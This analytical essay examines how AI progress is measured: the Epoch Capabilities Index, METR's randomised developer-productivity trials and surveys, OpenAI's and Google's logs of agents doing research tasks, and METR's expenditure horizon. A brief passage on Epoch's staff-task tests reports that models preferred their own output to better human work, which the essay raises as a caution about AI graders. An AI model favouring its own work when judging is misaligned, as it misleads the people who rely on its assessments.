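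A forecaster can use the rate of 14 points a year to estimate roughly how long a benchmark will stay useful. At that rate, the best models' scores would rise from 20% to 80% in eleven months on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and in two and a half years on one as shallow as WeirdML.

### Does a point always mean the same amount?

Under the index's equation, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on any one benchmark by a fixed factor. Ten points multiply the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI calls the scale linear and says that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but the equation doesn't establish that the two jumps are equal gains in capability.

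The argument that benchmark scores only rank models applies to the index too. If it is right, equal gaps on the index don't represent equal differences in capability, so the index can't show whether progress is speeding up. The distances between models depend on the assumed shape of the S-shaped curve σ, and other S-shaped curves can also fit benchmark scores.

The worked example shows the effect of that choice. The Gompertz curve, exp(−e^(−x)), climbs quickly at first and then approaches 100% slowly. Its mirror image, 1 − exp(−e^x), starts slowly and approaches 100% quickly. If we use either one in place of σ, we can still match all five scores exactly and keep A at 130 and B at 150, but C's value changes.

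| Curve | C's capability | Gain from A to B | Gain from B to C | Predicted score for C on the easy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (σ) | 170 | 20 | 20 | 95.3% |
| Gompertz | 180 | 20 | 30 | 96.8% |
| Mirrored Gompertz | 163 | 20 | 13 | 94.6% |

If the three models came out a year apart, progress was steady on the first scale, sped up by half on the second and slowed by a third on the last. All three scales rank the models in the same order. We could test which curve is right by giving C the easy test, but the predictions differ by only about two percentage points, which ordinary benchmark noise could easily hide.

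Even this assumes that one curve fits every benchmark. If each benchmark can have its own curve, we can put C anywhere above 150 and still match the data, so the scale shows only the order of the models.

The real index has far more data than the example, and the problem should be milder when testers keep adding benchmarks on which the best models score around 50%. Each new gain then falls on roughly the same part of the curve, so stretching the curve changes every gain by a similar amount. But the supply of benchmarks hasn't been steady. More than half of those that Ho and colleagues list came out in 2024 or 2025, and many test coding, mathematics or tool use, skills that developers were training their models in. Part of the index's faster rise since 2024 could therefore come from a change in the tests.

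Limited evidence suggests that the choice of tests matters. Epoch AI found no speed-up when it built a similar index from WeirdML alone, but it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. WeirdML also allows just five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training, so progress in other skills could have sped up without a similar change on WeirdML.

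### The case for the index

The best argument for the index is that it predicts models' scores on individual benchmarks, which it would do poorly if the benchmarks measured unrelated skills. Ho and colleagues compared predicted and actual scores using R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. This is weaker evidence than predicting new scores would be, because the index was fitted to these same scores.

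A harder test used METR's time horizons, which Ho and colleagues had left out of the fit. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon using about 60% of the models METR had measured, then checked it against the rest and reported an R² of 0.85. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gave 0.75 on its own, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath gave 0.97, but only about ten models could be compared, and a high R² is easy to get with so few. Merging the benchmarks seems to remove some of the noise in each one.

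The relation has also held up fairly well since Epoch launched the index, when a gain of about 5 points went with one doubling of METR's horizon. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, from November 2026, means 3.3 doublings a year. With the index rising 14 points a year, that is 4.2 points per doubling. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so a closer match would have been surprising. Individual models deviate more from the relation. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score 150, but METR estimated their horizons at 3 hours 34 minutes and 5 hours 20 minutes. The uncertainty in METR's estimates could account for that gap.

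I find none of this enough to rescue the claim of equal intervals.

In the worked example, three scales that disagreed about the pace of progress made almost the same prediction for the missing score, so we can't use good predictions to determine which scale is right. The match with METR doesn't show which is right either, because Ho and colleagues took the logarithm of the horizon before fitting their line. Largely the same group of leading models gains a steady 14 points a year on the index and improves about tenfold a year on METR's scale.

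Some useful conclusions depend only on how the index ranks models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, scored 157.3, a level the best models had passed by early March with GPT-5.4 Pro. That puts Kimi K3 a little over four months behind. Stretching the scale would not change this lag, because it depends only on dates and on which model is ahead. Noise in the scores still matters, since Kimi K3's interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7. But forecasters can more safely use the index to estimate how many months ahead or behind a model is than to measure its amount of capability.

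### What one number leaves out

Two models with the same score can be good at different things. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Epoch also publishes separate scores for fields such as mathematics. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, these scores are calculated by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and refitting only the models' capabilities. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as we'd expect from a model with a general score of 160.

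The general score depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes and how it divides them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. Some scores come from developers, who may report only their better results. Epoch tries to offset this with its own tests and independent leaderboards. It also sees some evidence that developers tune open-weight models, which anyone can download, to benchmarks more aggressively than closed ones. If so, the index makes the gap between the two look smaller than it is.

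Testers also have to decide how to score questions that a model's safeguards block. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how this happened to Claude Fable 5 on some benchmark questions. Testers could count a blocked question as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it, in which case the score partly reflects the older model's abilities. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, recorded that the older model was used on roughly 8% of the tasks in the firm's own index.

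These problems matter most at the top of the scale, where few benchmarks are still hard enough for the best models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the ARC-AGI series. On a benchmark as steep as the original ARC-AGI, the equation counts a rise from 98% to 99.9% as 14 points, or a year of progress. If 2% of the benchmark's official answers were wrong, it could not measure that rise. New, harder benchmarks have a different problem, because few models do well on them at first. Ho and colleagues think this leads their method to overestimate how hard those benchmarks are.

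### Averages and reliability

An average can also hide how reliable a model is. For the five benchmarks that Epoch runs itself, Ho and colleagues used the share of questions a model gets right on a single try. Two models could both score 97% by that measure, one because it always misses the same 3% of questions and the other because it has a 3% chance of getting any question wrong. If they had to answer each question correctly five times in a row, the first would still score 97%, but the second would score about 86% (0.97⁵). People can learn which tasks not to give the first model, but they have to check everything the second one produces.

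The ECI would give these two models the same score because it uses average scores. Requiring consistency wouldn't necessarily help. If it lowered every model's log-odds by the same amount, the fit would give the benchmark a higher difficulty and leave the models' ECI scores unchanged. A model's score would fall only if it was less consistent than the other models. Because the index compares models with one another, a record score doesn't guarantee that a model is dependable enough for a particular job.

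## METR's developer trials: whether AI makes programmers faster

An AI that is right most of the time can still slow its user down, because someone has to read its output, find the mistakes and fix them. Time horizons and index scores don't include that work, but a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 did. Experienced programmers did their usual work, with AI on some tasks and without it on others. The trial measured uplift, the gain in a person's speed or output that access to AI causes. For these programmers the uplift was negative, meaning that they worked more slowly with AI.

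The AI tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown it found is a historical result. The trial still matters because the developers misjudged their own uplift, and because METR's attempt to repeat it ran into a problem that affects everyone who tries to measure uplift.

### The 2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their project for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

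Each developer listed tasks the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

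The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts also predicted a reduction, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

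The developers had a reasonable idea of which tasks would take longer, as their predicted times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged how AI would affect their speed.

In screen recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the AI's output, which may explain the slowdown. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. This fits METR's earlier finding that maintainers work much faster than contractors, since AI can save little time for someone who is already that fast. Lack of practice with Cursor is a less convincing explanation, because developers who had used it before slowed down about as much as the rest.

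The slowdown is consistent with METR's benchmark results from the same period. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a change to these projects but left out tests and documentation that the maintainers required. A program that checks only whether the code works could pass such a change, but a developer would still have to finish it.

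### Why METR randomised tasks

Every task has two possible completion times, one with AI and one without, but researchers can observe only one of them. Comparing the tasks developers choose to do with AI against the rest would be misleading, because developers use AI for the tasks they think will suit it. Flipping a coin to decide whether AI is allowed on each task avoids this bias. With enough tasks, the two groups are alike on average except for permission to use AI, so any difference in completion times too large to be chance must be due to that permission.

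METR could have randomised developers instead of tasks, but 16 developers are too few. Suppose developers' times typically differ from the average by a factor of 1.5. With eight developers in each group, chance alone could easily make one group's times a third shorter or 50% longer than the other's, which would hide an effect of 19%. When METR randomises tasks, each developer works both with and without access to AI, so differences between developers largely cancel out.

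Tasks also differ in size, so Becker and colleagues adjusted for the developers' own predictions. In simplified form, they fitted

log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(predicted time without AI)

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The change in time is e^b − 1, so 19% corresponds to a b of 0.174. The adjustment made a real difference. The raw averages were 34% apart, partly because the coin had happened to allow AI on slightly harder tasks.

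Having developers describe their tasks before the coin flip also mattered. With AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had predicted the work would take. Since the work took 19% longer, they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked. If METR had measured productivity in lines of code, it would have reported a gain even though developers were finishing their tasks more slowly.

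However, randomisation balances only the tasks that developers submit, and only among people who agree to take part. Becker and colleagues had already noted in 2025 that developers who relied heavily on AI might be less likely to join.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code. It had 57 participants, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks for $50 an hour. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion times by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

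Both intervals include zero, so neither estimate on its own establishes a speed-up. The evidence that something changed between the trials is stronger. If we treat the first trial's 19% slowdown and the returning developers' 18% speed-up as independent estimates, the gap between them is about 2.3 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. This is only a rough check, because ten developers contributed to both estimates and the other six from the first trial didn't return.

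METR doesn't trust the size of the estimates because of a selection effect, meaning that the people or tasks measured differ systematically from those of interest. More developers than before refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held some tasks back from the study for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20, because it would be so painful if they were randomly assigned to be done without AI.

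A small amount of this can hide a large speed-up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine are ordinary tasks that take two hours each without AI, and AI cuts that time by 4%. The tenth takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it.

| Tasks | Without AI | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary tasks | 18 h | 17.3 h | 4% |
| One task that suits AI | 20 h | 2 h | 90% |
| All ten | 38 h | 19.3 h | 49% |

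If the developer withholds the tenth task, a perfectly run trial will report a saving of 4%, although AI halves the time needed for the full list. METR is somewhat reassured that only a minority of developers and tasks seem affected, which limits the bias. But the example shows that withholding even one task in ten can greatly reduce the measured saving in hours. METR's own estimate is somewhat less vulnerable because it is based on logarithms, and so averages the proportional changes across tasks. In the example, this method would give a saving of about 23% with all ten tasks included, so withholding the tenth would hide 19 percentage points instead of 45.

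Other problems probably pushed the estimate in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the slowest no-AI tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. The lower pay probably also made people less willing to let a coin flip decide whether they could use AI. A separate problem was that developers who ran several agents at once often worked on something else while an agent was busy, and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

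METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models materially speed up developers and that this type of trial is now unreliable. The speedup seems likely to be real, because the known biases mostly make AI look less useful than it is. But forecasters shouldn't extrapolate from the change between a 19% loss and an 18% saving, because the second figure depends on which developers chose not to take part.

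### Time saved is not value gained

Without AI, the developer might never have spent 20 hours on the tenth task, so it would be odd to say that AI saved 18 hours. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) separates three quantities that people confuse: uplift on the tasks someone would do without AI, uplift on the tasks they do once they have it, and uplift in the value of their work.

In one of METR's examples, an engineer can write documents, which take an hour each, or make code changes, which take five hours each without AI and one hour with it. The value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes. In an eight-hour day, the engineer produces the most value by spending four hours on each task, which yields 4 documents and 0.8 code changes without AI, and 4 of each with it.

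AI would let the engineer do the old day's work in 4.8 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 67%. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, an uplift of 200%. The value of the day's work rises from 1.79 to 4, an uplift of 124%. Under METR's assumptions, the uplift in value always falls between the other two. But METR assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task, and the 2025 trial gives us good reason to doubt that.

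This distinction affects the first method METR tried as a cheaper alternative to trials. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff ran in January 2026. A language model read each transcript and estimated how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. METR divided this estimate by the staff member's active time, measured by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed something. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven staff.

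METR treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on uplift because they cover only the tasks people brought to Claude Code, and some of that work wasn't worth much. In eight code changes that one person reviewed, work they wouldn't have done without AI made up 47% of the estimated time. The language model's estimates were also usually higher than people's, and METR had only 34 human estimates to compare them with. The person with the highest ratio ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, compared with between 1 and 1.5 for everyone else. A trial that times one task at a time could miss the gain from running several agents at once.

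### Asking people directly

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. It asked about the value of their work in three ways. For example, it asked how long they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers to the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI as without it. When asked about speed instead, the median respondent reported being three times as fast.

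Respondents answered the same question about three dates. They put their uplift in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. March 2025 fell in the middle of METR's original trial, when developers who thought AI was helping were actually slower. The respondents' recollection of 2025 is close to what the trial's developers mistakenly believed, though the respondents were different people doing different work, and many may really have benefited.

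METR looked for signs that the answers were unreliable. It removed 10 of the original 359 responses for contradictions or impossible values, and found that the remaining answers were moderately consistent with one another. Someone who makes the same error every time can still give consistent answers, so METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the work of two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. The 2025 trial may have made them cautious, perhaps too cautious, or AI may help less with the work they do.

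The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been the most eager to answer.

Self-reports can't reliably be corrected by a standard amount, because nothing suggests that their error is constant or even always in the same direction. The 2025 developers believed they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI, when their real speed was 0.84 times normal, so they overstated it by a factor of about 1.5. Applying that factor to the survey would reduce the median speed-up from 3 times to 2. But *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants estimated their gain at about 35% and had actually gained more. Self-reports can show that people value AI and feel its value growing, but they are a poor basis for a number in a forecast. This also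 applies to the median fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026, which Kwa (2026) also discounts.

### What other studies found

Companies have run much larger trials in which they randomly assigned developers to groups. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three of these trials, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers who received an AI assistant that suggested code completions finished 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the slowdown METR found, because the developers and tools were different, and people can finish more tasks by dividing the same work into smaller pieces.

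Becker and colleagues thought AI might help more with unfamiliar code, but a later trial by Anthropic offers little support for that. In it, 52 mostly junior engineers completed two tasks with a programming library that none of them knew. According to InfoQ (2026), the group with AI wasn't significantly faster and scored 17% lower on a quiz about the material. But a trial of that size could miss a moderate gain in speed, and people who are trying to learn aren't only trying to finish quickly.

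Most developers who use the newer agents did not get them through random assignment. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. They used engineers who never adopted either tool to predict how much work the adopters would have completed without them. Adopters merged 24% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier and, as they should have, found no effect.

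That check makes it less likely that the adopters were already pulling ahead, but it can't rule out a change in their work that coincided with the rollout. The same study found that engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used the agents on five or more days than in weeks without them. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who work for a company that sells one of these tools, call this an association, since people may use an agent most when they have the most suitable work.

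The choice of which output to measure matters at least as much as the choice of comparison group. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers. By the time developers had moved on to autonomous agents, they were saving 180% more changes to their code, but working on only 50% more projects and making only 30% more software releases. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. They attribute the smaller gains at later stages to the human work between writing code and releasing it, which AI hasn't sped up as much.

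A forecaster could therefore take 180%, 30% or nothing from a single study, depending on what "productivity" means. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, with a typical study using about five. For AI research, finished and useful work seems to matter more than lines of code or saved changes, so the smaller estimates are probably the better guide.

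### Losing the comparison group

Even the Microsoft study's 24% measures what agents added for engineers who had been able to use Copilot in their code editors for years, not the effect of AI compared with no AI. As AI tools spread, more studies will compare one generation of tools with the next. Adding their results together won't reliably give the total effect of AI, because the people, tasks and measures change from study to study.

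Restoring a true no-AI group becomes more expensive as AI improves. At $50 an hour, METR would pay $100 for a task that takes two hours with AI, but $1,000 if the same task were randomly assigned to the no-AI group and took 20 hours. The tasks that AI speeds up most are the most expensive to include, and they are also the ones developers most want to withhold. Higher pay would help with recruitment but raise the cost further.

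METR has considered assigning each person to work either with AI or without it for the whole study. This would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks, but would give people a stronger reason not to join. Researchers can also supply the tasks themselves. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a trial in which a company's robot programmers set aside two full days for tasks they hadn't chosen. One group worked with an AI agent and the other without, and they swapped on the second day. Most people will agree to give up an agent for one day. But the programmers had six tasks a day, each with a time limit, and a trial like this can't include a task that takes 20 hours without AI.

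People's reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that it helps them. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the question was hypothetical, and would like to repeat it with a real chance that respondents lose access. Even then, the answers would show only how much the tools are worth to employees, who might pay a lot to avoid tedious work even if AI does it no faster.

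## AI on real research work: company logs and staff tasks

Without a comparison group, researchers can't measure how much faster AI makes people, but they can count how often it succeeds at the tasks people give it. OpenAI published such a count for its own research staff in September 2026 and updated the figures in November. Google DeepMind released a similar chart in October. These tasks involve vague requests and faulty tools, which benchmarks mostly leave out. But nobody timed a person doing them, so their lengths are estimates.

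### How OpenAI scored its agents

The September report covers January to July 2026. OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts records of other agents' work, to analyse sessions in which researchers had used coding agents. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. OpenAI measured a task's difficulty by the estimated time a human would take to do it. It judged success against evidence of how the task had turned out (the ground truth) and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Its monthly chart omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 different users, which keeps a few heavy users from determining a month's result.

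Excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes could affect the measured success rate. If a fifth of the tasks are uncertain and agents succeed at 46% of the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37%, if every uncertain task failed, to 57%, if every one succeeded.

Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents often had human help. Over the last six months of the data, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks. If OpenAI had found a 40% success rate for tasks of that length, for example, agents would have completed fewer than 20% of them unaided.

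OpenAI's November update gives success rates for tasks that agents completed on their own. It uses a revised method, so its figures don't continue the September series. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's figures, and the other two come from fitting METR's S-shaped curve to them.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
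| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3-fold |

We calculate the October horizons by treating every task in a range as if its length were the range's geometric midpoint, which is 2 hours 50 minutes for the first range and 5 hours 39 minutes for the second. The log-odds of success are −0.16 at 2 hours 50 minutes and −0.62 at 5 hours 39 minutes, so they fall by 0.46 each time the length doubles. An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, which the curve reaches when we halve the shorter length 3.4 times, to about 16 minutes.

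Success also depends on the kind of work, and a single time horizon for "research" averages over these differences. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that run finished models. For broader categories between August and October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

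### Naam's gap between benchmarks and real work

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that figures like these show that AI is far less capable than the benchmark charts imply. He puts the 80% horizon in real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure, and he says the gap is growing.

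He raised the figure that OpenAI's data gives directly to 16 minutes, to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the tools that agents use. Our curve gives 16 minutes without adjustment, but it extrapolates a long way down from only the two longer ranges. His unadjusted figure is lower, so agents probably fail at short tasks more often than our curve predicts, as they would if requests were unclear or tools were broken.

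Neither version is precise. If we raise the success rate for the shorter range by two percentage points and lower the rate for the longer range by two, our estimate becomes 34 minutes. The opposite change makes it three and a half minutes. The estimate also depends on how many tasks we assume were impossible. If nobody could have completed 10% of the tasks in each range, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be 26 minutes, and if the share were 20%, it would be 44 minutes.

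For Google, Naam relies on a chart released with the Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show how fast the horizon is growing. The model's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is at least compatible with a short horizon. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says that humans remain involved even where AI automates some components.

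The benchmark side of the comparison is also a projection. Multiplying Naam's horizons by his gaps gives about 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google. Naam derives these figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR measurements, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five index points. The figures differ by a factor of 1.4, close to the 1.5 that the rule gives for the three-point gap between GPT-6 Astra (169) and Gemini 4 Argon (166, according to Mantell and Stewart).

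The longest measured 80% horizon he cites is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Even without the projection, then, the horizon is 15 times his OpenAI figure and 27 times his Google figure, though newer models would presumably do better than Mythos Preview.

The size of the gap also depends on the choice of an 80% success threshold. At 50%, METR's November tests gave the best public models horizons of up to 27 hours, about 12 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's October figures. The threshold affects the growth rate even more. Between March and October, our 50% horizon doubled every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months, while our 80% horizon grew at a rate of one doubling every 19 months. Only the 80% rate supports Naam's claim that real-world progress is slow. The rates differ because success improved proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattened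 the curve of success against task length, as also happened with Claude Opus 4.5. Naam's comparison, which covers June to October, also uses 80%, so I wouldn't use it to forecast slow growth without checking the 50% horizon.

An agent can be useful even when its success rate is below 80%. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours and an agent has a 46% chance of completing it. Letting the agent try first saves 83 minutes on average, minus the time the researcher spends on instructions and checking. If that takes 20 minutes, the researcher still saves about an hour on average. This may help explain the result of a small poll in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). Of 28 OpenAI researchers, 27 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024.

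The calculation assumes that checking reliably catches failures. According to TechRadar, agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to fix. Where checking takes nearly as long as doing the task, a horizon at 80% or higher is the better guide.

### What could explain the gap

Some of the gap may arise because the two measurements are based on different people's working times. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and on METR's own software problems such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimated how long one of OpenAI's own researchers would take, a 16-minute task there could be an 80-minute to nearly five-hour task on METR's scale. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to between 1.8-fold and 6.6-fold.

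Naam accepts that experts may be up to ten times faster but replies that the gaps are much larger than tenfold. Dividing his figures by ten to allow for this leaves gaps of 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold. These are about two doublings, or six to seven months of progress at METR's latest rate. Undivided, the 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 18 months.

OpenAI describes the classifier's estimates only as the time "a human" would take. The difference between insiders and outsiders could explain most of the gap if that human is an OpenAI researcher, but none of it if they are a typical outside programmer. Even if it explains most of the gap, METR's number wouldn't be a good guide to how long a job an AI lab can hand over, because the lab cares about its own researchers' time. Naam would still be right that forecasters shouldn't apply benchmark horizons directly to work inside companies.

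The classifier may also misjudge the time, whichever human's time it is estimating. For a study of a public programming contest, METR (2026) asked a language model to estimate the human effort behind six improvements and compared its estimates with those of the people who made the improvements. The model's total was 37% too low. One contributor reported 40 hours of reading and experiments for a small change that the model estimated at about seven hours. If OpenAI's classifier underestimated by the same proportion, the 16 minutes would become about 26. But the classifier could also overestimate, because when METR studied its own staff's Claude Code sessions, the language model usually gave longer times than people did.

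Even random errors that cancelled out on average would put some long tasks in the shorter range and some short tasks in the longer one, which would bring the two success rates closer together. The fitted curve would then be too flat and the 80% horizon too short.

OpenAI's logs contain only the tasks researchers chose to delegate, so the overall success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. The agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code to run finished models. If a third of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were writing this code, the overall rate would be 43%. If researchers began delegating the two equally, it would rise to 52% with no change in the agents. According to Infobae, OpenAI itself warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate.

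We can't tell which way this biases the result. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will hand over more of those tasks, so the success rate will rise faster than ability. But researchers who come to trust agents may give them harder and vaguer tasks of the same estimated length, which would have the opposite effect. Giving every model the same tasks would avoid this problem.

### Epoch's tests on its own staff's work

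Epoch AI has built a small set of such tasks from its own work, and its staff grade the results. The effort began in February 2026, when Anson Ho, a researcher there, tried to automate his own job. The AI systems failed every task. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an article by Claude Opus 4.5 that looked fine but was wrong in so many ways that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch. He gave AI a 5% chance of doing that task to a usable standard by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by around late 2028 or early 2029.

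In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong and colleagues graded each result against a rubric of what they would expect from an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work, and the 35% they missed probably included the harder items. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

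The November round covered six models, including two newer ones, and again none met the employee standard on any task. Hong gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 a score 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The round had 11 tasks, as in October, so a 17-point gap equals the difference between zero and full marks on about two tasks, too few to establish that Fable 5.2 is better at office work in general. But a forecaster relying on the index would have expected the two scores to be close.

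The best OpenAI score was also 65% in October. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's gain of roughly five index points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did not change the average on these tasks.

No model met the standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always make automation look some way off. A forecaster should also count the tasks that leave the list. The November results show some progress of this kind, since two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor, though not of an employee.

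On research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's logs, because an AI classifier helped decide whether agents had succeeded. OpenAI required a known outcome, which should limit the problem, but this can't help much when the quality of the work is a matter of judgement.

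### The expenditure horizon

None of these success rates accounts for cost. An agent that completes a task after running hundreds of experiments may be a worse choice than a person who needs three. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that includes cost, the expenditure horizon, for problems with a continuous score, such as making a program run faster. METR plots how much people and agents improve the score at each budget, counting the cost of running both the agent and its experiments. Agents usually do better at first and then slow down, so the two curves cross. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which they cross, above which people achieve more for the same money.

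An agent that beats a person with a budget of $1,000 can't do so again with the next $1,000. METR's explanation is that agents find only certain kinds of improvement. Once they have found most of those, spending more helps little, while people can still find the other kinds.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight specialised chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two prolific contestants, who estimated that six of their records took 142 hours and produced a combined gain of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also used a language model to estimate the hours behind all the recent records and, after correcting for its tendency to underestimate, got about 16 hours for each 1%. At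 $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

This is probably too low, because one of the two contestants also reported spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about the contest. Spread across his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours the two reported for their six records.

METR then let six models work alone from record 78, set in March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. An earlier attempt from a much older record had failed as a test because the models remembered later records from their training data. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their programs, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, and its final program was about 1.5% faster than the starting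 point. GPT-5.5 was next, with a gain of about 1%.

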